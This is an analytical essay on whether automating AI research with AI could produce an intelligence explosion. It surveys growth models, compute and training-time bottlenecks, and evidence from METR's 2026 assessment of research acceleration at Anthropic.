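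Fixed hardware could also make the next large improvement harder to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might look unremarkable, or even worse than existing ones, until someone tries it in a large model. AI systems could propose many such methods, but a company with a fixed stock of chips could test only a few at full size.

These results depend on a very long extrapolation, because the largest models tested had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and needed a tiny fraction of the computing power of a leading model in 2023. Better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data, and they cover only the period before reasoning models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes to the Transformer the equivalent of about 20% of the total gain, measured in logarithms,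 compared with 72% in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

Still, the two analyses agree that computing power and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. Chan and colleagues conclude that this biases existing estimates of r upwards for a world where hardware grows slowly or not at all.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to separate them. A company could randomly assign researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how much each group improves the software. It could also train old and new methods on the same data to measure how much of the progress came from better data. Testing whether small-scale improvements still work at full scale would be much more expensive, because it requires training runs that only a few companies can afford.

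## Growth models: what happens when AI does the research

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies to a company in which AI does all the research and research takes only thinking. The estimates of r from the software records depend heavily on the second assumption, because treating experiment compute as an additional, fixed input cuts every estimate to a third. Economists have built models in which research consists of many tasks, AI can do only some of them, and labour, chips and time cannot freely replace one another. Most of these models keep the idea production function, with its duplicated effort and rising difficulty, but change what goes into research effort, R.

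### Weak links

In a task model, either people or machines can do each task, and automation moves a task from people to machines. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this approach to AI in work that first appeared in 2017. According to the summary in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*, they concluded that bottlenecks may hold growth back, but that growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

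The effect of partial automation depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra output on one task makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links", because even unlimited output on all the others leaves the total limited by the scarcest one. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

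The limit is easy to calculate. Suppose L human researchers spread their time evenly over all research tasks, and AI then takes over a share α of the tasks. The researchers move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1−α) times as much human labour as before. If AI labour on the automated tasks became unlimited, research output could rise no higher than

L (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

At 90% automation, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. If σ is 0, total output equals the output of the scarcest task, so it can rise only tenfold. If σ is 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, or one divided by the average of 1/output. The automated tasks contribute nothing to that average. The remaining 10% of tasks each contribute a tenth of what they did before, so the average falls to a hundredth of its earlier value and research output rises 100-fold.

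| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | 366 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times | 134,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 for the whole economy, and a recent model of AI research uses 0.61. At 99% automation, the ceilings they give differ by a factor of almost 200. Nobody has estimated σ directly for AI research tasks.

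Reaching the ceiling also takes a lot of AI labour. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, research output rises 11-fold when AI labour is worth ten times the human workforce, 55-fold at 100 times, and 93-fold at 1,000 times.

The ceiling is lower if people cannot change tasks. The exponent then becomes −σ/(1−σ), so 90% automation yields at most a tenfold gain at σ = 0.5 and no gain at σ = 0. Jones and Tonetti apply this version to GDP. If machines became infinitely productive at all the tasks software now does, which make up about 2% of GDP, output would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5. Infinite productivity at cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise output by 50% at σ = 0.5, or by 18% at σ = 0.3.

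### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much weak links have mattered in the past. In every sector they examined, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. But improving machines at a fixed set of tasks raises productivity less and less. If American business had automated no more tasks after 1950, its productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower.

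The weakest part of this work is the measurement of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks each industry had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in the business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Their growth model adds a feedback loop in which ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one version, machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business, and economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

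In the slower version, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether 3% of tasks stay human forever or machines eventually take over all of them. An observer therefore could not tell from decades of growth data which future was coming.

The dates transfer poorly to an AI company. In this model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI cannot take over research any sooner than it takes over everything else. Jones and Tonetti also set β at 3, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy, where ideas have become harder to find much faster than in software. (Income can still explode with so high a β because, in the computer version, each doubling of the stock of ideas makes machines about a thousand times as productive at each task.)

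The possibility of a slow explosion matters more than the dates. Even a loop strong enough to run away may take decades if some tasks take that long to automate. A permanent bottleneck would eventually stop the acceleration, but perhaps only after enormous gains. If 3% of research tasks always required humans, research output could rise to at most about 150 times the human level at σ = 0.3 and about 8,000 times at σ = 0.61.

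### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli applied the task model to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026. In the model, the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed, and AI can improve in two ways. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research work a unit of computing power supplies on those tasks.

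Doing a task better counts as efficiency because Tadepalli treats one outstanding attempt at a task as equivalent to many adequate ones. Tadepalli criticizes others for applying the same assumption to whole researchers, though it is easier to accept for one task than for a career.

Efficiency gains alone can speed up progress only so far, because people still have to do the remaining tasks however cheap AI labour becomes.

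Capability gains alone fail because research output can never exceed the sum of human and AI labour. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 9,000, it gets at most 10,000 researchers' worth of output. Once it reaches that level, teaching the AI systems to do more tasks only spreads the same chips across more tasks.

To turn this into a test, suppose that each 1% rise in the level of technology, A, raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. The supply of AI labour then grows as A^η, and the ceiling grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research effort follows whichever of the two grows more slowly. Putting each into the idea production function gives two conditions:

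efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Self-sustaining acceleration requires both an efficiency condition and a capability condition to hold. The efficiency condition is that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the supply of AI labour. The capability condition is that each doubling also more than doubles the ceiling. Very fast progress on one does not make up for slow progress on the other.

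In this model, AI never automates all of research, but a company could still enter an intelligence explosion if the share of the work that only people can do keeps shrinking fast enough.

### From time horizons to automated research

Tadepalli's figure for efficiency returns is the 1.07 given earlier from the software records. Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the horizons of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

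Tadepalli converts horizons into a share of research by assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no task that is longer. The share then depends on how much work there is at each length. Among the tasks in METR's tests that skilled people had completed, tasks longer than four hours made up 74% of the working hours, and tasks longer than eight hours made up 37%. A curve fitted to the long tasks implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

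Growth in training compute lengthened horizons too, and it would stop if hardware were fixed. Tadepalli attributes about 46% of the growth to software, which gives

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

Here 1.31 is the steepness of the fitted curve, 0.458 is software's share, and 1.93 is the horizon's growth in log points a year. The denominator is 1 − σ, where σ is 0.61, times the growth of research staff. With returns of 3.45, each doubling of cumulative research divides the human-only share by about 2.5 and multiplies the ceiling by about 11.

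The figure is well above 1, but it depends on a curve fitted to only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Including tasks down to one hour makes the curve much flatter and lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead also lowers them to about 1.4, and making both changes lowers them to about 0.5.

METR's tasks also have clearer goals than real research, and computers can score them automatically. AI systems might become able to complete a week of well-specified programming before they can do the hour of thinking needed to judge whether that programming is worth doing. If so, task length is a poor guide to which work will still need humans.

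Horizons have since grown faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. With Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged, this would raise the capability returns to about 4.1 but leave the efficiency returns at 1.07. METR also found horizons of up to 27 hours on its new tasks, longer than any task used to fit Tadepalli's curve.

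### What the 49% counts

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from ranges that cover the published evidence, and checked which conditions held in each.

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so acceleration sustains itself | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

As Tadepalli points out, the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges chosen for the simulation's inputs. For example, the simulation treats every value of σ from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely because there is no direct estimate. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws, but that would fall to about 37% if the central estimate of efficiency growth were a fifth lower and rise to about 72% if the estimate were a fifth higher.

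The inputs also cover years in which companies kept adding chips and staff, but the conditions assume that both stay fixed. And the model leaves out some of the most important possibilities. It omits experiment compute and training time, both of which could make an explosion harder. It also omits full automation and treats AI systems that surpass the best human researchers only as more efficient systems, so it could miss an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about what to research.

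The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because it depends only on which of the two returns is lower. Efficiency returns were lower in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

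However, this result is about the long run, and the limit could be different at first. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if expert-level AI systems needed no more computing power than today's models. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that the company could generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on a task that would take a person one working day. They say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

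Suppose a company had 2,000 human researchers and 10,000 times as much AI labour. With σ at 0.61, the tasks only humans can do would be a tighter limit than efficiency until AI could do about 97% of research. Before that point, making AI labour cheaper would add little, but getting AI to do one more kind of task could add a lot.

### Experiments at the frontier

Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power needed to run the AI researchers, but they would also need computing power to test their ideas. If more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, an explosion could still happen with a fixed stock of chips. If it can't, millions of AI researchers could be left waiting to run experiments on the same machines.

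In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily research labour and research compute can replace each other. Their σ measures this substitution, not substitution between research tasks. Tadepalli reports that they got opposite answers from two definitions of the compute input. When they counted all research compute, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When they counted experiments at the scale of the leading models, σ was −0.10, effectively zero, so labour could not replace compute at all.

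Suppose labour and compute start out equally important and a company increases its research labour a thousandfold without adding chips. Research effort rises about 330-fold if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is zero. The formula Ho and Whitfill used to adjust their estimates of r has a σ of 1 and gives compute two thirds of the weight, so research effort would rise tenfold.

The two estimates are far apart even after allowing for sampling error (the standard errors are 0.34 and 0.18). The disagreement depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

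If experiments have to grow with the largest training run, better algorithms don't relieve the shortage of computing power. Suppose each experiment has to use 1% as much computing power as the largest run. A company that can run 1,000 experiments a month can still run only 1,000 after its software becomes twice as efficient, because the gain applies equally to the experiments and the largest run.

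Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, though they stress that the data are limited. They also give reasons to doubt that experiments must grow this way. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and further research could improve these extrapolations. AI systems might also favour approaches that need less computing power, or find improvements by reasoning alone.

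These replies are plausible, but most of them describe ways to get more from each experiment. Choosing better experiments gives only a one-off gain, as with the steel-wire factory's projects. Progress would keep accelerating only if small experiments continued to predict the behaviour of increasingly capable models, and the published evidence does not settle whether they would.

### Training time

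AI researchers may also have to wait for the next model to finish training. According to Chan and colleagues, the longest training runs take three months or more. In the earlier example with r at 3, the fifth doubling of software took 4.8 days. Discoveries could not come that fast if each one depended on a better model that took three months to train.

Better training methods can shorten the wait for a training run, but the more of an efficiency gain a company uses to save time, the less it can use to make the model more capable. After a tenfold gain in training efficiency, a company could cut a 90-day run to nine days and get a model as capable as before, or keep the run at 90 days and get a more capable one. Companies can also avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run, although nobody knows how far that can go.

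Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that capability cannot become infinite in finite time if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however large the improvements are. Only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount.

Growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time. Suppose each generation takes three months, the first doubles capability, and every later gain is the square of the one before. Capability then rises 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold in successive generations, or nearly 33,000-fold in a year. Ruling out infinite capability therefore does little to limit how much it could grow in the first year.

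Conversely, even small improvements could in principle add up to unlimited growth if generation times shrank towards zero quickly enough. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep making their successors faster to train, which would have this effect if the speedups never stopped. Ord instead expects training time to reach a minimum, which seems right for any process that has to move data through physical chips.

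Some discoveries may also have to come in sequence, as Yudkowsky suggested for human science, and extra researchers cannot speed those up. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this problem for the usual method of inferring an explosion from historical growth rates. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked these growth models only against growth of a few percent a year. In their simplest form, the models imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in finite time, which is impossible in real research.

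### Chips and the wider economy

Assuming fixed hardware simplifies the arithmetic, but AI could also speed up research on chips, and better chips would run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors with two feedback loops. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

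A simplified example shows how two weak loops can add up to a strong one. Suppose AI does all software research and a share a of hardware research, and that the supply of AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by hardware performance. If σ is 1, progress accelerates when

r for software + a × r for hardware > 1

If r is 0.8 for software, as in Tadepalli's estimate that counts experiment compute, and 5 for hardware, as in Bloom and colleagues' figures for chip density, software alone falls short of the threshold of 1. But if AI also does just 5% of hardware research, the sum is 0.8 + (0.05 × 5), or 1.05.

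Davidson and colleagues get a similar result in a simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity within six years. In Jones and Tonetti's faster version, growth doesn't reach a singularity until almost 2060. The difference is probably mostly because Davidson and colleagues assume that AI has already automated all software research at the start.

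The hardware loop is slower in practice than the formula implies. A better chip design doesn't improve the chips already in data centres, and factories need time to make new ones. Weak links also limit what 5% automation can achieve. If σ were 0.5, automating 5% of hardware research could never raise its output by more than about 11%, so AI's share of the work would have to keep growing to raise output further. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, so the pace of automation outside software matters a great deal.

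### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Most of these conditions describe a later stage, when AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the feedback is strong enough today. They draw AI progress as a diagram in which each arrow shows how strongly one quantity affects another, and they calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the strengths of its arrows. For example, if a 1% gain in algorithms raises capabilities by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capabilities speeds up the search for algorithms by 0.5%, the loop has a strength of 0.4.

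In the diagram, a bottleneck in human judgement, experiment compute or the compute for running AI researchers would weaken the arrow from capabilities to algorithms. A bottleneck in data or training compute would weaken the arrow from algorithms to capabilities.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare the loop with current data. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point gain on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from the speed-ups AI engineers report that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. They call this a rough calculation, and research may not speed up by the same amount as engineering.

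The 9% is consistent with Tadepalli's results because AI still supplied a small share of research effort in the years both papers draw on, so a better model could speed up only part of the work. As AI takes over more tasks, the same improvement in a model should have a larger effect. Cunningham and colleagues find that the gain per point has been rising, and METR's November 2026 finding of faster progress at Anthropic also fits this expectation.

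Chan and colleagues reach a more worried conclusion from much of the same evidence. They think the gains from AI assistance have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it, and that there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion. This is a reason to take an explosion seriously, but not an estimate of how likely it is. Their case is strongest on diminishing returns, where most estimates of r are above 1. They call the evidence on experiment compute mixed, and they have only indirect evidence on hard-to-automate tasks and no direct evidence on training time.

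Acceleration could also be narrower than the growth models suggest. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI systems that get better at optimizing AI research from systems that get better at economically valuable work in general. These abilities may improve at different rates because of the data available for training. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI models can practise on problems with answers a computer can check. AI research has some of the same advantage, because an AI system can change a training program and measure whether it runs better. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment, so AI systems could become much better at building AI systems while improving more slowly at finding new drugs.

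## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so their internal records should show whether research is getting faster. Outsiders rarely see those records, but METR spent eleven weeks in autumn 2026 studying Anthropic's. It published as much as Anthropic would allow in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

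### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

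Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the work is right. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how the index places easy and hard tests on a single scale. Under different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

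When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The estimate would also fall if Anthropic had sped up and its rivals had not, in which case the higher figure could still be right for Anthropic.

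Pooling companies can also mislead in the other direction. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic had become a bigger share of the total.

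Unreleased models meaningfully change METR's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with the same rate of progress before and after. The newer internal models do not fit that pattern.

### Causes, bottlenecks and missing evidence

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, this would mean that AI adds 0.8 times the old pace and other factors add 0.2 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

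Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

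*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. These findings are compatible with falling research productivity. Chip makers kept up their pace by adding effort, and a company that adds effort even faster could speed up for a year or more even as ideas became harder to find.

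Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose where the redactions mattered, but not what they covered. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

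METR's judgment deserves some weight because it kept control of its conclusions and had seen data that its critics had not. But METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticizing redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR assigned a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

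Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than twofold.

First, models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods, which Anthropic has sometimes called "compute multipliers". Suppose progress was three units a year, one from training compute and two from better methods. If training compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total to six units requires five from better methods, 2.5 times the old rate. If the two sources had contributed equally, better methods would have to arrive three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

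Second, finding better methods takes both researchers and experiment compute. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so research effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute. With compute on its old path, doubling effort takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, which gives her range of four to nine.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The previous growth in staff and chips was enough to offset rising difficulty at the old pace, but not at the new one. Cotra guesses that after several months at the new pace, researchers must be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

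The returns to research effort, r, determine how quickly that requirement rises. If r is 1 and labour is sped up five times at the start, research effort has to be 41% higher to keep up the new pace once software is half a doubling ahead of its old trend. Labour alone has to supply that increase, so its speed-up has to double from five times to ten. If software had been doubling every nine months, as in Tadepalli's average, and then improved 2.5 times as fast, it would be half a doubling ahead after about three months.

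After a year it would be two doublings ahead, and labour would have to be about 80 times as productive as without AI. Nothing METR heard suggests a speed-up of that size. If AI kept progress at twice the old pace for a whole year, then either r was well above 1 or experiment compute grew faster than before. If neither is true, AI caused less of the acceleration, or caused it for less time, than the headline suggests.

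Cotra's second step also squares any error in the first. The table applies her assumptions to the range of estimates that METR considered plausible. She assumes that better methods supplied two thirds of earlier progress and that AI labour caused the whole acceleration.

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of finding better methods | Labour speed-up needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.1 times |
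| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times (METR's central judgment) | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 times | 4 times | 16 times |

Cotra's estimate of ten is therefore very uncertain, as she says. It also describes faster researchers rather than more of them. She asks readers to imagine that each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have matched this by hiring any number of people. If she is right, the duplicated effort that weakens large human research teams would not reduce the gain much, although the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

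### Research compute as a second cause

On November 28, Karthik Tadepalli objected that experiment compute had probably grown faster than before. He argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is used to build the final models, but not in experiment compute.

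Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. With research compute unchanged, software progress would be 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. Quadrupling research compute as well would multiply the rate of progress by another 4^0.45, or 1.9, for a combined fourfold speed-up. On a log scale, the productivity gain accounts for 55% of that speed-up and the added compute for 45%.

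Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour, 36% to research compute and, as before, 20% to other causes. With this split, if compute grew in step with labour, researchers would need to be only 2.5 times as productive for better methods to arrive 2.5 times as fast, compared with 6.3 times as productive in Cotra's version.

Some of the interviews support Tadepalli. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, quotes a researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Anthropic could afford more chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

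But that total includes chips that serve customers, and steady growth cannot by itself explain a change of pace. Tadepalli's argument depends on research compute having grown faster than before, which he infers from Anthropic's incentives. Extra chips may also have become more expensive or been hard to take away from paying customers. According to Barlark, AI labour would get the full 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of its use. Tadepalli finds it implausible that Anthropic was simply slow to move its chips, because that would mean it had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

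METR and Tadepalli may partly be using different definitions. If Anthropic bought the extra research compute only because AI had made it worth buying, AI was a cause of the whole 80%. But the narrower share, which excludes the effect of that compute, matters more for a software intelligence explosion, because a company with fixed hardware could not buy more compute.

### Eight times as much code

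Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses internal data to argue that AI is already speeding up the company's work. It reports that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. It also says that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

To estimate how writing more code affects research as a whole, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. In the simplest model, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

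One would expect the answer to depend heavily on how well extra code can make up for a lack of thinking, planning and discussion. If it hardly can, faster coding should be worth little. Kwa found that the answer barely changes, because researchers adjust how they spend their time:

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up of coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Overall gain in productivity |
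|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers cut back on coding and have much more time for everything else, so an eightfold rise in output means that AI must have made coding enormously faster. When code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up produces the same output. The two effects cancel almost exactly when output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

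The calculation depends on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and accounting for this reduces the productivity gain to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code may also be longer. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the productivity gain to about 2. Some of the new code is also barely useful, such as a project-diagram tool that nobody would have built by hand.

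Kwa estimates about 2.5, but stresses that this is his own opinion and that not everyone at METR shares it. He thinks longer code is unlikely to explain most of the increase. Output per contributor was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it then rose to 5.8 times and later to 8 times.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Anthropic counts merged code, so review delays should already have lowered its figure. However, a company could also merge more code by reviewing it less carefully.

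Under Greenblatt's formula, a 2.5-fold gain makes better methods arrive about 1.7 times as fast. If better methods supplied half to two thirds of earlier progress, the overall pace would rise by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, which is at the low end of METR's range and close to its estimate for all developers. Kwa's figure covers the second quarter and counts only help with coding, so AI could have been contributing considerably more by October. Getting from 2.5 to Cotra's figure of ten is still hard without a large speed-up in the rest of a researcher's work.

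### Staff estimates and the developer trial

Anthropic's employees report speed-ups closer to Cotra's figure. In a March 2026 survey, the median respondent said AI had raised their output fourfold. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system in October, staff put the gain from the best internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treated the poll results as very loose evidence.

These reports may not measure the productivity gain that matters for growth. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research explains that for a true fourfold speed-up, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee do all their work, including meetings, four times as fast without AI. An employee who finishes a program in an hour instead of a day has not become four times as productive if the program was only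 a small part of the week's work. Redwood considered a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely at the time.

METR's earlier experiment is the best reason to distrust self-reports. Between February and June 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had reduced the time their tasks took by about 20%, but AI had increased it by about 20%.

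The trial provides little evidence about how useful AI is now. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that a larger trial they began in August 2025 produced unreliable results. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost many of the people AI helped most. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, and time spent on a task was hard to measure when a developer had several agents running at once.

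If Anthropic's staff misjudged their speed by the same proportion as the 2025 developers, a reported 12-fold gain would be about eightfold. But there is no reason to expect the same error, especially when people are comparing their work with a way of working they have largely given up. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said the company's staff survey offered little evidence about overall risk, citing the survey's sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In its own survey that month, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work, since people can do much more work without producing much more that their team wants.

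### Less supervision and better experiments

By Anthropic's count, the share of its research work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This measure is closer to automation in the growth models than lines of code are, because it counts work that people have mostly handed over to AI.

In the task model of the previous section, automating 26% of research tasks could multiply the output of research labour by at most 1.8 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, or 2.2 if it is 0.61, even with unlimited AI labour on those tasks. The total gain could be larger because AI also helps people with the tasks they still do. It could also be smaller, because the measured share rises when AI does extra work that nobody would have done before.

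Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. Five months of rapid growth are not much to extrapolate from. The tasks AI takes over last may also be the hardest to specify, and the early part of the curve contains no information about them.

Choosing which experiment to run is one of those harder tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model or the human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments in both cases, so differences in programming skill did not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of the 24 experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months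 since December 2025.

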